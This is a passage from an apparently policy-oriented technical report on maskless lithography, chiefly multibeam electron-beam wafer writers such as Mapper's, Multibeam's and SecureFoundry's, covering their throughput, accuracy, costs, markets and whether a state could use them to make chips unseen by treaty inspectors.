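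Advantest of Japan and Vistec of Germany both started from the shaped beam. Advantest placed several columns side by side, each with its own beam and its own stencil of ready-made characters. Each column switches its beam off by deflecting it into a stop. Electrons in one column don't disturb those in the next, but each beam has a fixed current density, and the width of the columns limits how many fit above a wafer. Vistec instead put several shaped beams, each with its own switch, into a single column. This saves space, but the beams repel one another in the lenses they share. The American company Multibeam still uses separate columns, with one beam in each, as Lapedus reports in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*.

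### Mapper's 13,260 micro-columns

Mapper Lithography, a spin-off from Delft University of Technology, came closest to a working production machine. Marco Wieland, its chief technology officer, co-founded it in 2000, according to ASML's *Marco Wieland*. Mapper's engineers gave each beam its own tiny lenses, so the beams never had to cross or pass through a common opening.

De Boer, Dansberg and colleagues describe the full design in *MAPPER progress towards a High Volume Manufacturing EBDW system*. One electron source feeds 13,260 micro-columns, each carrying 49 smaller beams, for a total of 649,740. Five chips switch the beams on and off. TSMC made the chips, and Mapper then etched almost 130,000 holes through each one, one for each beam it switches. To switch a beam off, the chip deflects it so it misses an opening further down. Optical fibres carry the instructions as pulses of light,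 which detectors on the chip turn into voltages.

Together, the micro-columns span 26 mm, the width of a scanner's field. The wafer moves underneath while all the beams sweep sideways over 2 µm, so each group of 49 beams writes a strip slightly wider than that. One pass of the wafer writes a whole column of chip-sized fields.

Mapper planned to put 170 µA on the wafer, or about a quarter of a nanoampere per beam. Because each beam carried so little current and the beams never met at a common point, repulsion between electrons was no longer the main limit. The design was limited instead by how much current could fit into a spot 25 nm wide and how many hundreds of thousands of spots the engineers could keep uniform.

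The voltage was only 5 kV, a tenth of what IMS used, because high-voltage lenses can't be made small enough for such a dense array. Slower electrons also clear the resist at a lower dose and heat the wafer far less. At 5 kV, 170 µA delivers less than one watt, compared with the roughly 100 watts that a fast 50 kV machine would have to remove. But slow electrons scatter more inside the resist, which blurs the finest patterns.

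Handling the data was a large engineering job. Each group of 49 beams needed 3.5 gigabits of data per second, and the machine had to correct the pattern for small errors in each beam's position while writing. For the full design, that meant recalculating 8 terabytes in four seconds. De Boer and colleagues planned to do it with 1,560 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

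Mapper aimed for 10 wafers per hour from this machine and proposed to reach 100 by clustering ten machines. The target of 10 looks physically reasonable. A prototype wrote contact holes at a half-pitch of 32 nm (half the distance at which the pattern repeats) with a dose of 42 µC/cm². By the time formula given earlier, 170 µA delivers that dose to a whole wafer in just under three minutes, which leaves about half of the six minutes available per wafer for alignment and movement. Each machine would have occupied only 1.1 by 1.65 metres of floor.

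### TSMC's trials

TSMC became Mapper's first customer. MAPPER Lithography's *MAPPER and TSMC Take Next Step in Exploring Multiple E-beam Lithography* (2008) announced an agreement to ship TSMC a machine for 300 mm wafers, aimed at the 22 nm node and beyond. Mapper delivered it in 2009, and sent another to CEA-Leti, a French research institute in Grenoble.

These early machines had only 110 beams. Lin, Wang and colleagues used one to write parts of a logic circuit with a 32 nm half-pitch on a full-size wafer (*Imaging performance of production-worthy multiple-E-beam maskless lithography*, 2009). In February 2010, TSMC said that its machine was repeatedly printing features that immersion scanners could not. Its head of research, Shang-Yi Chiang, said the results had met aggressive objectives and that multiple electron beams were among the technologies that would become the standard.

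The trials supported the claim about resolution, which was never the main doubt, but provided little evidence about speed. Even if each of the 110 beams had carried the full current planned for a micro-column, the total would have been 1.4 µA, and one layer at 42 µC/cm² would have taken almost six hours. Mapper also still had to show that neighbouring beams would produce a continuous pattern. In a separate test on its own machine, it joined the patterns written by adjacent beams over an area of 50 by 3 µm, with errors below 25 nm.

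Chiang said TSMC's programme covered every viable multibeam technology, and the company also worked with KLA-Tencor on reflective electron-beam lithography (REBL). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had asked KLA-Tencor for 5 to 7 wafers per hour at a half-pitch of 45 nm. Petric and colleagues wrote that the system had to extend to 16 nm to be commercially viable. Freed, Gubiotti and colleagues gave a goal of 100 wafers per hour in *Reflective electron-beam lithography performance for the 10nm logic node* (2012).

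If shot noise sets the dose, Mack's eightfold loss of throughput per halving of feature size applies, and a machine that wrote 5 to 7 wafers per hour at 45 nm would write one every three or four hours at 16 nm. *Reflective electron-beam lithography: progress toward high-throughput production capability* reports that the team printed TSMC's test patterns at 45 nm resolution, but it still describes 100 wafers per hour as a goal.

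### What the FLX-1200 achieved

Mapper's first product, the FLX-1200, used half of one of the full design's five beam areas, which gave it 65,000 beams, a tenth of the planned number. Mapper installed it at CEA-Leti and stated a throughput of one wafer per hour for patterns down to the 28 nm node. An optical sensor aligned each wafer to the same marks that immersion scanners use, so a factory could print some layers with a scanner and write others with the beams.

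Based on beam current alone, one wafer per hour is plausible. A tenth of 170 µA would deliver 42 µC/cm² to a whole wafer in about half an hour, leaving another half hour for everything else. By August 2017, all 65,000 beams were working, the current had reached 80 per cent of the target for the next model, and Mapper gave the writing time as 85 minutes per wafer.

The best direct evidence for the claim is in *Multiple e-beam direct write enters pre-production mode*, by Pradelles, Reche and colleagues. They report exposing a 300 mm wafer in one hour, whatever the pattern density, and show a photograph of the result. But their report covers the machine's first exposures, which used a "pre-programmed blanker". Presumably this means that the switching pattern was fixed in advance rather than streamed live. If so, the test showed that the source, lenses and stage could cover a wafer in an hour,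 but it did not test live data delivery, one of the hardest parts of the machine.

CEA-Leti and Mapper also published a standardised test in which the FLX-1200 exposed 100 fields, each 5 by 5 mm, in less than an hour. The pattern was dense lines with a half-pitch of 60 nm. The fields covered 25 cm², about 3.5 per cent of the wafer.

A full wafer would probably take less time than scaling up by area suggests, which is up to 28 hours. The machine writes in passes across the wafer, and a pass takes about as long whether the fields along it are close together or far apart. If the fields were in a ten-by-ten grid and the machine wrote each column in a single pass, the test took ten passes. The beams covered a width of 13 mm, so a full wafer would need about 23 passes and take a little over two hours at most. The test is therefore consistent with Mapper's claim but doesn't prove it.

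It gives firmer information about quality. Line widths varied by less than 10 nm (all errors here are three standard deviations), which is a lot for a line 60 nm wide. In a similar test, the engineers measured 824 places, each written by a different group of beams, and traced most of the variation to differences between the groups, since thousands of micro-columns were, as one would expect, hard to keep alike.

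The stitching error was 15 nm and the overlay error 25 nm. A 60 nm contact hole that lands 25 nm off target misses more than 40 per cent of the line it should touch. The machine builds its pattern from strips 2.2 µm wide, so a 5 mm field contains more than 2,000 joins where stitching errors can occur, and a field as wide as a scanner's would contain nearly 12,000. Errors of this size might be tolerable in coarse wiring but are too large for the dense layers of a 28 nm chip.

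Other results suggest that the machine could have improved. In August 2017, Mapper reported lines with a half-pitch of 42 nm, a stitching error of 12 nm and an overlay capability of 15 nm, provided that engineers calibrated the stage and matched the machine to the scanner. In an earlier experiment, engineers wrote half of an array of dots, then wrote the other half without unloading the wafer. Across 480 measured sites, the two halves agreed to within 7 nm in one direction and 5 nm in the other. Much of the remaining error must have come from unloading the wafer and matching one machine to another, problems that scanner makers have had decades to work on.

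The tests showed that the FLX-1200 could write fine lines over a whole wafer with tens of thousands of beams, in hours or less per layer. They didn't produce a working chip or show how long the machine could run before the beams drifted out of specification.

### Bankruptcy and sale

A Dutch court declared Mapper bankrupt on 28 December 2018. According to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet, wellicht doorstart* (2018), the company had about 270 employees and had struggled for years to raise money. Its accountant warned every year that it might not survive. The Dutch government, which had given Mapper €21.4 million in support in 2010 alone, then called in its loans, and the company ran out of cash.

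Guido de Boer, Mapper's operations director, told the newspaper *NRC* a few days before the bankruptcy that more than €400 million in investments, loans and subsidies had gone into the company. He also said that the technique now really worked and that the first results from a machine just delivered to France were good. He had good reason to sound optimistic in public while the company was looking for a rescuer, but the published measurements support a weaker version of what he said.

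ASML (2019) announced on 28 January that it would buy Mapper's intellectual property and offer jobs to its research and assembly staff, but did not disclose the price. Van Gerven's *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper* summarises *NRC*'s account of the sale. The US military had first worked with a contractor to save Mapper. When that plan failed and the technology came up for sale, the Pentagon grew worried, partly because Mapper had earlier approached potential investors from China. The Pentagon pressed the Dutch government to step in, and Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, turned to ASML, which outbid the other interested parties.

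The Pentagon evidently thought a slow wafer writer was worth keeping from rivals. Its reasons may have had little to do with mass-producing chips, since Mapper had by then begun promoting the machine as a way to give every chip a unique pattern for security.

### Ten hours for a mask

IMS, meanwhile, succeeded commercially with much the same idea. Its 2014 mask writer took up to 15 hours to write a full mask. The company installed two more at customers' sites in 2015, and in 2016 it fitted all three with electronics that handled data ten times as fast. Klein and Platzgummer report that the improved machine, the MBMW-101, could write any 100 by 130 mm layout, however complicated, in less than 10 hours.

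At the same rate, a 300 mm wafer would take more than two days per layer, which is too slow for a chip factory. But a mask only has to be written once, so if it prints 3,000 wafers, ten hours of writing adds 12 seconds to each. A mask is also easier to write accurately in one respect, because the blank plate has no earlier layer to line up with.

IMS also faced weaker competition in mask writing, where it only had to beat other electron-beam machines, whereas a wafer writer has to compete with a scanner that prints 250 wafers per hour. According to Klein and Platzgummer, shaped-beam writers needed 30 hours or more for the most complex masks, already over the industry's limit of 24. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-beam Sees The Light* cites a survey in which one mask took 60 hours in 2013, and writing times had been rising by about 25 per cent a year. Mask makers therefore had an immediate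 use for a machine with 1 µA of beam current.

In 2019, IMS followed this model with a second generation, which mask shops use to make EUV masks for the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. In 2023, it released a version for older nodes that writes a mask in 3 to 5 hours, and another with almost 600,000 beams for the most advanced masks. NuFlare, the Japanese company that had dominated the market for single-beam mask writers, released a multibeam machine based on the same principle in 2022.

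This success rules out unreliable beam switching as an explanation for the failure on wafers. In commercial production, hundreds of thousands of electron beams can switch reliably for hours at a time, with no stray defects large enough to spoil a mask. IMS has not shown that the beams can carry a hundred or a thousand times as much current.

### Why the wafer writers stopped

Only some of the reasons Mapper failed would hold back a government trying to evade a treaty. It wouldn't need customers, but it would face the same physical limits.

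According to van Gerven, ASML considered electron beams as a successor to DUV but decided around 2000 that they would never be fast enough. So far, that judgement has been correct for mass production. Eighteen years after Mapper was founded, its best machine was still more than a hundred times slower than a scanner. Chipmakers also wanted direct writing for their finest layers, where it is slowest.

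Physics only partly explains why work on multibeam writers stopped. The calculations didn't rule out Mapper's 10 wafers per hour, and the FLX-1200 fell short of that rate because it had a tenth of the beams. Mapper had said that its electron source could already support ten times as many. EUV had started out even slower.

EUV's progress certainly hurt Mapper. Van Gerven writes that once EUV began to look practical, Mapper turned from mass production to chips with unique patterns. De Boer, looking back in 2023, treats EUV's arrival on the market as the point when the industry's choice seemed clear. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* says the first consumer products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Mapper had gone bankrupt only months earlier.

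But KLA-Tencor seems to have given up much earlier. Semiconductor Engineering reported, apparently in 2014, that the company was leaving direct writing to concentrate on its inspection business. The report relied on unnamed sources, and KLA-Tencor declined to comment. DARPA had put more than $100 million into REBL by then. Chipmakers' commitment to EUV may have been the cause, but EUV's success can't have been, because it wasn't yet ready for production. Semiconductor Engineering noted that only a few chipmakers were still interested in direct writing.

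That left the market for small batches. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, told the trade magazine *Bits&Chips* in 2019 that it was very small and driven mainly by the US military. "We're talking one tool a year at most," he said. Wennink had a reason to play down the market, since ASML bought Mapper's technology a week later and Keijzer had already visited him to ask for help. Still, his estimate fits the other evidence. Mapper would probably have found investors if several chipmakers had been waiting to order an FLX-1200. De Boer believes that low-volume production remains a real need that EUV can't serve economically, but that need may be too small to support a company with 270 employees.

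Mapper closed for lack of money, which seems to have resulted mostly from the other problems. The machine wrote too slowly for mass production, EUV gave chipmakers little reason to wait for a faster version, and the remaining customers were too few to pay for finishing it. This account is an inference from the timing and from what the people involved have said, and a better-funded Mapper might have reached several wafers per hour.

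A government could supply that funding, since €400 million is a modest sum for a national weapons or computing programme. One wafer per hour might be acceptable to a state that had no other way to make unregistered chips. The expertise would be harder to obtain. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML’s multi-e-beam metrology tool delayed*, ASML did not continue Mapper's work on direct writing but gladly took on the engineers, whose knowledge of multiple beams was useful for its inspection machines. Wieland now works on those machines too.

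## Electron-beam wafer writers on sale or in development in 2026

Makers of wafer writers have mostly stopped trying to compete with scanners. They now sell to laboratories, defence suppliers and factories that make small batches, roughly the market where Wennink expected sales of one machine a year. Two American companies, Multibeam and SecureFoundry, have machines that write with several beams at once. Companies in Europe, Japan and China sell single-beam machines. Nearly all the performance figures come from the makers, and nobody outside the companies appears to have published measurements of the newest machines.

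### Multibeam's separate columns

David Lam founded Multibeam in 2010. He also founded the equipment maker Lam Research, in 1980, but no longer has any connection with it. Multibeam's machines hold an array of miniature columns, each with a single beam, that write different parts of the wafer at the same time while the stage moves. The newest model has about 18 columns, according to Lapedus. Engineers therefore have to keep only about 18 beams matched, compared with Mapper's 65,000, but so few beams can't easily carry much current.

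US defence money paid for the first machine. *Skywater fab adopts e-beam lithography* (2020) reports a $38 million Department of Defense award for a system at SkyWater, a contract chipmaker the department supports. The system was meant to write the wiring layers of chips without masks at the 45 nm node and larger. SkyWater (2024) announced that it had received the machine in July 2024.

The resolution of this first machine is uncertain. Clarke noted in *Multibeam brings back e-beam lithography, Skywater buys in* that Multibeam disclosed neither the resolution nor the number of beams at launch. SkyWater's *Multibeam E-Beam Lithography System* claims features below 50 nm on 200 mm wafers, while Lapedus gives a resolution of 80 nm. The first figure may refer to isolated lines and the second to dense ones.

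In 2025, Multibeam raised $31 million, less than a tenth of what Mapper had spent. Converge Digest's *Multibeam Raises $31M for its Expand E-Beam Lithography* names the lead investors as Onto Innovation, an equipment company, and Lam Capital, the venture arm of Lam Research. The venture arms of UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, also took part. Onto's chief executive said he was interested in the fine wiring that joins several chips in one package. None of the investors' reasons it reports involved replacing scanners in advanced logic chip production.

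The second generation, called MBX, followed in July 2026. Multibeam's *Our Products* gives these specifications, all of them company claims:

- The narrowest lines are 30 nm wide if isolated and 50 nm if densely packed.
- The machine takes wafers of 150, 200 or 300 mm, and square panels 310 mm across.
- The beams run at 5 kV, the voltage that Mapper used.
- Overlay error is less than 30 per cent of the line width.
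- Each writing chamber typically processes one or two wafers per hour, and a system has up to three chambers.

For dense lines 50 nm wide, the overlay specification allows an error of up to 15 nm. Mapper's FLX-1200 had an overlay error of 25 nm in its published test, though the company said in 2017 that careful calibration and matching to the scanner could reduce it to 15 nm. ASML's newest standard EUV scanner achieves 0.9 nm. Multibeam doesn't present the MBX as suited to leading-edge logic or memory. In an earlier talk, described in Multibeam's *Security Lithography*, Lam said "our sweet spot is 45nm and above".

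The machine's first announced buyer is National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, with shipment planned for 2027. Multibeam (2026) says the university will use it for teaching, research and joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers, mainly to write the connections between chips in a package. Burn Lin, whose team at TSMC tested one of Mapper's first machines, is now a professor at the university. He praised the MBX's speed "in comparison to single-beam systems", which are much slower than scanners.

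### What the speed claims amount to

Multibeam often describes its speed as a multiple of that of other electron-beam machines, and the multiple varies. Lapedus reports a factor of 10, one of Multibeam's own pages gives 21, and Ken MacWilliams, the company's president, has claimed 100. The product page also gives a range of 10 to 1,000.

None of these speedup factors can be converted into chip output without knowing which machine was used for comparison and what pattern it was writing. A 10-nanoampere spot beam would take 41 days to write a dense layer on a 300 mm wafer at 100 µC/cm². A machine ten times as fast would take four days, and one a thousand times as fast would take an hour. A factor measured on a few square millimetres of test pattern also might not hold for a whole wafer, because loading and alignment take up a different share of the time.

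The figure of one or two wafers per hour is more useful, but Multibeam doesn't state the dose, pattern density or line width behind it. Mapper needed a dose of 42 µC/cm² at the same voltage. As a rough estimate, writing half the area of a 300 mm wafer in an hour at that dose would take a total current of 4.1 µA, or about 230 nanoamperes in each of 18 columns. That is 23 times the current Hougs and colleagues used for their larger exposures, and each beam would have to stay narrow enough to draw the lines. If the pattern covered only 5 per cent of the wafer, 23 nanoamperes per column would be enough.

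The claimed rate looks plausible for sparse patterns and for coarse wiring, where the beams can be wider and carry more current, but doubtful for the dense layers of a logic chip. Even at the claimed rate, three chambers would write three to six wafers per hour, while an immersion scanner can average 250.

Multibeam claims up to 25 wafers per hour per chamber for writing identity codes. Each code covers a tiny part of its chip, so the beams have little to draw, and this figure can't be used to estimate how fast the machine could write a complete layer.

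### SecureFoundry's 65,000 beams

SecureFoundry, in Fort Worth, Texas, has a machine with far more beams. Lex Keen, a former technical director in the Marine Corps' cyber command, founded the company in 2016 to make specialised chips for the military and intelligence services. SecureFoundry (2025) says its Hyper-Beam Array writes with 65,000 separately controlled beams and suits nodes from 22 to 65 nm. The machine scans each wafer twice so that the second pass can fill in anything the first missed. Keen said it had patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes during testing.

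Several details suggest that SecureFoundry's design came from Mapper. The number of beams matches Mapper's FLX-1200, and SecureFoundry says that the architecture was "originally pioneered in Europe". *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System*, a conference abstract by Emanuel, Choi and colleagues from SecureFoundry and the University of Connecticut, describes a multibeam writer and cites only one paper, which is about Mapper's machine. One co-author of the abstract, Denis Shamiryan, has the same name as the general manager of Mapper LLC, the Moscow subsidiary that made Mapper's electron optics, and is probably the same person. SecureFoundry also has a site in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, according to Dallas Innovates.

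Together these details make a connection with Mapper very likely, but its nature is unclear. SecureFoundry might be running an old FLX-1200, or might have built a new machine with help from former Mapper staff. ASML bought Mapper's intellectual property in 2019, and SecureFoundry doesn't appear to have explained publicly what rights it holds.

Mapper also had expertise outside the Netherlands, at its Moscow subsidiary. Rusnano, a Russian state technology investor, helped finance the subsidiary, which began mass-producing electron-optical parts in 2014 with about 30 staff. The lens arrays were among the hardest parts of the machine to make, but a working writer also needs switching chips, a data system and a wafer stage.

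Keen's speed claim fits what Mapper achieved. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area of a 100 mm one, so writing it at the same rate would take about two and a quarter hours, longer than the 85 minutes Mapper reported. The claim about nodes is harder to accept. Emanuel and colleagues give no measurements, and SecureFoundry's announcement gives none for line width, stitching or overlay. The FLX-1200's measured overlay error of 25 nm was too large for the dense layers of a 28 nm chip. SecureFoundry may have improved on that, and it offers to print some layers with masks and write only the others.

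Other companies may not be able to buy the machine. SecureFoundry says it operates the system only in secure US facilities, so customers would order chips from the company. But *SecureFoundry Inc*, its entry in the directory of the industry association SEMI, lists it as an equipment manufacturer, which suggests it might eventually sell machines.

### Single-beam machines

JEOL of Japan and Raith of Germany make spot-beam writers for laboratories and specialist factories. Lapedus gives Raith's machine a resolution below 5 nm. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists a slightly coarser measured line width, 8 nm or less, for its EBPG 5200, a Raith model, with overlay and stitching accurate to 12 nm. The machine takes wafers up to 200 mm wide and writes them in fields no more than a millimetre across. Its lines are much finer than Multibeam's,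 but it would need weeks or months to write a dense layer over a full wafer.

Vistec, the German company that once tried to put several shaped beams in one column, still sells machines with one shaped beam. They can write 300 mm wafers, and character projection speeds them up. AZoNano's *Vistec Showcases Momentum in E-Beam Lithography for Photonics and Advanced Semiconductor Applications* (2026), which reproduces a company announcement, says that these methods substantially increase throughput but doesn't give a figure in wafers per hour. At the average current of the shaped-beam mask writers discussed earlier, a dense layer would take about four days.

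China unveiled its own machine, Xizhi, in Hangzhou on 13 August 2025. Zhejiang University developed it mainly for research on quantum chips. The Hangzhou government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) claims an accuracy of 0.6 nm and a line width of 8 nm. The line width is credible, since the Raith machine in Shanghai achieves the same. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret because it could refer to how precisely the machine positions its beam within one field, which is much easier than aligning a whole wafer with the layer below.

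Xizhi is a 100 kV machine and is already on sale, according to Chen's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025). TrendForce reported in *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (2025) that a client had tested it, and Wccftech reported that it takes hours to write a wafer. If its beam current is similar to that of a typical research machine, it could write only sparse patterns in that time. In eight hours, a 10-nanoampere beam can expose about 3 cm² at 100 µC/cm², or 0.4 per cent of a 300 mm wafer. That is easily enough for a few quantum devices but not for a wafer of processors.

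Xizhi therefore makes China less dependent on foreign suppliers for research machines but does not give it a way to mass-produce chips. No Chinese company appears to sell a multi-beam wafer writer, though a government programme to build one might not be public.

### Who buys them, and for what

Prototyping is the most obvious use of direct writing. An engineer can change a design and start on a new wafer without waiting for masks, or put a different version of the circuit on every chip of one wafer. In *Accelerating Innovation With An E-Beam Lithography System*, Blais and Yeap describe how Multibeam's machines use CATS, the same software that prepares layouts for mask writers. A designer's existing files therefore need little special treatment. Blais and Yeap work for Synopsys, which sells CATS.

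Advanced packaging may become the larger market. Makers of AI accelerators mount several chips side by side on an interposer, a base with fine wiring that connects them. The chips often shift slightly as the factory attaches them, so wiring printed from a fixed mask can miss its contacts. A wafer writer can measure the shift and redraw the wiring to fit. Multibeam claims it can write such wiring with lines 200 nm wide. A wafer writer can also write an interposer as large as the wafer, while a scanner has to join several exposures to print anything larger than its field. A company could use a wafer writer to finish AI accelerators whose processors were all made with ordinary masks.

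Photonic chips, which guide light, often contain long, smooth curves that suit an electron beam. Makers of compound semiconductors, such as gallium nitride for radio equipment, have bought a number of Vistec's machines. They can use the beam for the smallest parts of each transistor, which cover little of the wafer, and print the rest optically.

Defence buyers want small numbers of many different parts. SkyWater advertises its machine for the read-out chips behind infrared sensors and for other chips too big for a scanner's field. SecureFoundry offers to make replacements for parts that other factories have stopped producing. A military customer may need only a few hundred copies of such a part, and might also prefer a supplier that never sends the design to a mask shop.

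### A different identity in every chip

A mask prints the same pattern every time, so it can't give each chip its own number. Manufacturers usually add one afterwards by blowing tiny fuses or programming a small memory. Lam argues that this method requires extra circuitry and three or four extra masks, and that attackers can sometimes defeat it.

Multibeam proposes writing each chip's identity into it during manufacture. The factory would print nearly everything with masks, and the wafer writer would add a code to one layer. Lam recommends the lowest layer of vias, the vertical connections between levels of wiring. The machine would presumably include some vias and omit others, so that each chip's circuitry produces a different number. A database could then link that number to the chip's history.

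Mapper had already tried something similar. CEA-Leti's *Marked e-beam lithography* describes a prototype, presented in 2018, that wrote security codes into the metal wiring of individual chips and worked with a standard 40 nm process. The Dutch company UniqIC planned to make a security chip called Sand Grain on Mapper's machine in the second half of that year, according to eeNews Europe's *Dutch collaboration aims to bring secure ICs and support to market*. Mapper went bankrupt in December 2018.

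If the idea catches on, factories that print everything else with masks will have an ordinary commercial reason to keep a wafer writer beside their scanners. The same machine could write complete layers, though more slowly, so an inspector could infer very little from its presence alone.

### When writing costs less than a mask

Direct writing saves the price of the masks but adds to the cost of each wafer. Because a factory can choose the method separately for each layer, the calculation works one layer at a time:

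V = m / (w − s)

V is the number of wafers at which the two methods cost the same, m is the price of one mask, w is the cost of writing the layer on one wafer, and s is the cost of printing it with a scanner. Writing is cheaper for fewer than V wafers.

Jones's estimate of $1.2 million for a 28 nm mask set, divided among 45 masks, gives about $26,700 per mask. Machine prices are harder to find. The University of Central Florida's *Next Generation Computing Hardware* budgeted $5.2 million in one-off funding for a package that includes an advanced electron-beam writer, so $5 million is a reasonable ceiling for a research machine. The $38 million award for SkyWater's system presumably covered development as well, so it is a high estimate for a multi-column machine. The table uses $10 million, a guess between the two.

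The calculation also assumes that a machine lasts five years, runs 70 per cent of the time and costs a tenth of its price each year to operate. A $10 million machine then costs about $490 per hour. Printing a layer with a scanner costs perhaps $20 per wafer. The calculation assumes that both methods produce the same share of working chips, which favours direct writing.

| Machine | Assumed price | Time per layer | Extra cost per wafer | Break-even |
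|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-column, at the faster claimed rate | $10 million | 30 minutes | $225 | 119 wafers |
| Multi-column, at the slower claimed rate | $10 million | 1 hour | $470 | 57 wafers |
| Multi-column, at SkyWater's contract price | $38 million | 1 hour | $1,840 | 15 wafers |
| Shaped beam, dense layer | $5 million | 4.1 days | $24,000 | 1 wafer |
| 10-nanoampere spot beam, dense layer | $5 million | 41 days | $240,000 | None |

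Writing one dense layer on a single wafer with a spot beam costs nine times as much as buying the mask. Laboratories use spot-beam machines economically because they write small areas. If Multibeam's claimed speed holds, a multi-column machine breaks even with buying a mask at somewhere between a dozen and a little over a hundred wafers. If dense layers take ten times as long as the company says, the $10 million machine breaks even at 5 to 11 wafers.

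A 300 mm wafer holds some 600 chips of one square centimetre, so even 57 wafers would produce about 34,000 chips before any losses, which is enough for many defence parts.

Direct writing has an advantage when designs are revised, because every change to a masked layer means buying another mask. It also saves time, which the formula leaves out. However, small customers can share a mask set by putting several designs on it and splitting the price.

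Masks cost more at advanced nodes, but finer patterns also take longer to write. At 7 nm, a set of about 92 masks costs $10.5 million, or about $114,000 per mask. A hypothetical $10 million wafer writer with a current of 1 µA would take 19.6 hours per wafer to draw such a layer, and direct writing would cost as much as the mask at about 12 wafers. No company sells a wafer writer that can do this, and the real dose would probably be higher than this estimate assumes.

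A commercial factory would therefore have little reason to write several hundred wafers of one design, but a government hiding its production from inspectors would have one. The number of machines it could get would limit its output.

### How many exist

Only two to four wafer writers with many beams or columns can be identified, though an unannounced sale to a military customer could easily have gone unnoticed. SkyWater has one in Minnesota. SecureFoundry has at least one, which it calls the first of its kind in the United States. One or two of Mapper's later machines went to Grenoble, and it is unclear whether they still work. Multibeam mentions a growing installed base but names only SkyWater, and the machine for Taiwan won't ship until 2027.

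Single-beam machines are much more common. Vistec claims a "double-digit number" of installations in compound-semiconductor factories alone. The Taiwanese version of its announcement, 聯合新聞網's *Vistec展現電子束微影製程在光子學新應用* (2026), puts the number at several dozen. It also reports that Vistec is installing a machine for 300 mm wafers at Taiwan's semiconductor research centre. The University of Tokyo recently received a smaller one. Including JEOL's and Raith's machines, the worldwide total is probably in the hundreds, mostly in universities and research institutes, but this is a guess. A hundred spot-beam machines at 10 nA each would together deliver 1 µA, the same current as one multibeam mask writer.

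## Other maskless methods, and chips that need only a few written layers

A factory can also draw a pattern from a file with light or a very sharp tip. If it prints most of a chip with registered masks and writes only the layers that make the design different, even a slow machine can finish many more wafers.

### Light and scanning tips

A laser writer focuses light to a spot and sweeps it across the resist, switching it on and off as the data file requires. This is an ordinary commercial service. MacDermid Alpha, which sells masks, also writes customers' designs straight onto wafers for prototypes and small runs. Diffraction, not repulsion within the beam, limits how finely a laser writer can draw. The narrowest dense lines a lens can print have a half-pitch of roughly

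λ / (4 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. An immersion scanner with 193 nm light and an NA of 1.35 gets 36 nm, close to the 38 nm that ASML quotes. A violet laser at 405 nm with an NA of 0.9 gets 113 nm in theory, and commercial laser writers usually stop at a few hundred.

Micromirror machines project a whole image at once by shining light on a chip covered in tiny mirrors. Each mirror tilts to send light to the wafer or away from it, so the chip works as a mask that changes thousands of times per second. A chip with two million mirrors that switch 20,000 times per second delivers 40 billion pixels per second. If each pixel is 100 nm wide and exposures don't overlap, that covers a 300 mm wafer in about three minutes. With pixels on the 5 nm grid used for the finest electron-beam patterns, it would take almost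 20 hours. Real machines are slower because they overlap exposures to smooth the edges.

Zone-plate arrays replace the single large lens with many small, flat ones, each made of concentric rings that focus light. Henry Smith's group at MIT used an array of about a thousand, each producing a spot of light that could be switched on and off separately, and moved the wafer underneath. With 400 nm light, the method has produced dense lines roughly 150 nm wide. A thousand spots that each switch 100,000 times per second would need a little over three days to cover a 300 mm wafer on a 50 nm grid.

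These optical methods could draw the top wiring of an advanced chip, where lines are often several hundred nanometres wide or more, and the wiring in its package, but none of them can draw the chip's transistors or lowest wires.

Scanning probes, by contrast, can write very fine patterns, but only slowly. One type uses a heated tip to evaporate the resist and can make lines about 10 nm wide. Another passes a current through a tip to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, which is as fine as a pattern can get. A tip moving at a millimetre per second and clearing a path 10 nm wide would take about 220 years to cover a 300 mm wafer. Finishing in a day would require about 80,000 tips, all working at once and staying sharp. Probes are useful for making a few experimental devices, but a treaty inspector could safely ignore them.

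### Methods that still need a master

Atom-beam lithography also seems to be maskless. The Next Web (2026) reported that Lace, a Norwegian start-up, was raising $40 million in March 2026 for a machine that uses helium atoms instead of light. The company says its beam is about 0.1 nm wide and can print features up to ten times smaller than current machines can. A report on SemiWiki called the EU project behind the technology "mask-less".

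The project's own description contradicts this. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the method uses "dispersion force-based masks" and aims for 2 nm features. The mask is a thin membrane with a calculated pattern of holes. At this scale the atoms behave as waves, and the waves from different holes add up or cancel to form the pattern on the wafer. The calculation has to include the dispersion force, a weak attraction between the atoms and the edges of the holes. A mask makes sense here because the electric fields that steer electrons have little effect on neutral atoms.

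Experiments by university groups also used masks, and their results were much coarser than Lace's target. *Neutral Atom Lithography Using a Bright Metastable Helium Beam* reports an edge resolution of 63 nm for atoms sent through a metal grid. Reeves, Corder and colleagues used a physical mask in *Structures of ~100 nm Size Produced by Atom Lithography with Metastable He*. Nounu's *Mask Development for Nano-Scale Atom Beam Lithography*, from the University of Houston, describes a version that floods a stencil with helium. Lace doesn't appear to have published a speed in wafers per hour, and *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho* (van Gerven, 2026) puts commercial sales in the next decade.

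Nanoimprint needs no projection optics, but it needs a patterned plate called a template. SemiAnalysis' *Nanoimprint Lithography* explains that the machine prints droplets of resist onto the wafer and presses the template into them, bending it slightly so that the centre touches first. Uko (2026) reports in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* that the Chinese company Prinano claims to have made photonic chips on 200 mm wafers this way, at 90 per cent lower cost. The claim concerns photonic chips, which guide light and are much more tolerant of defects than AI processors.

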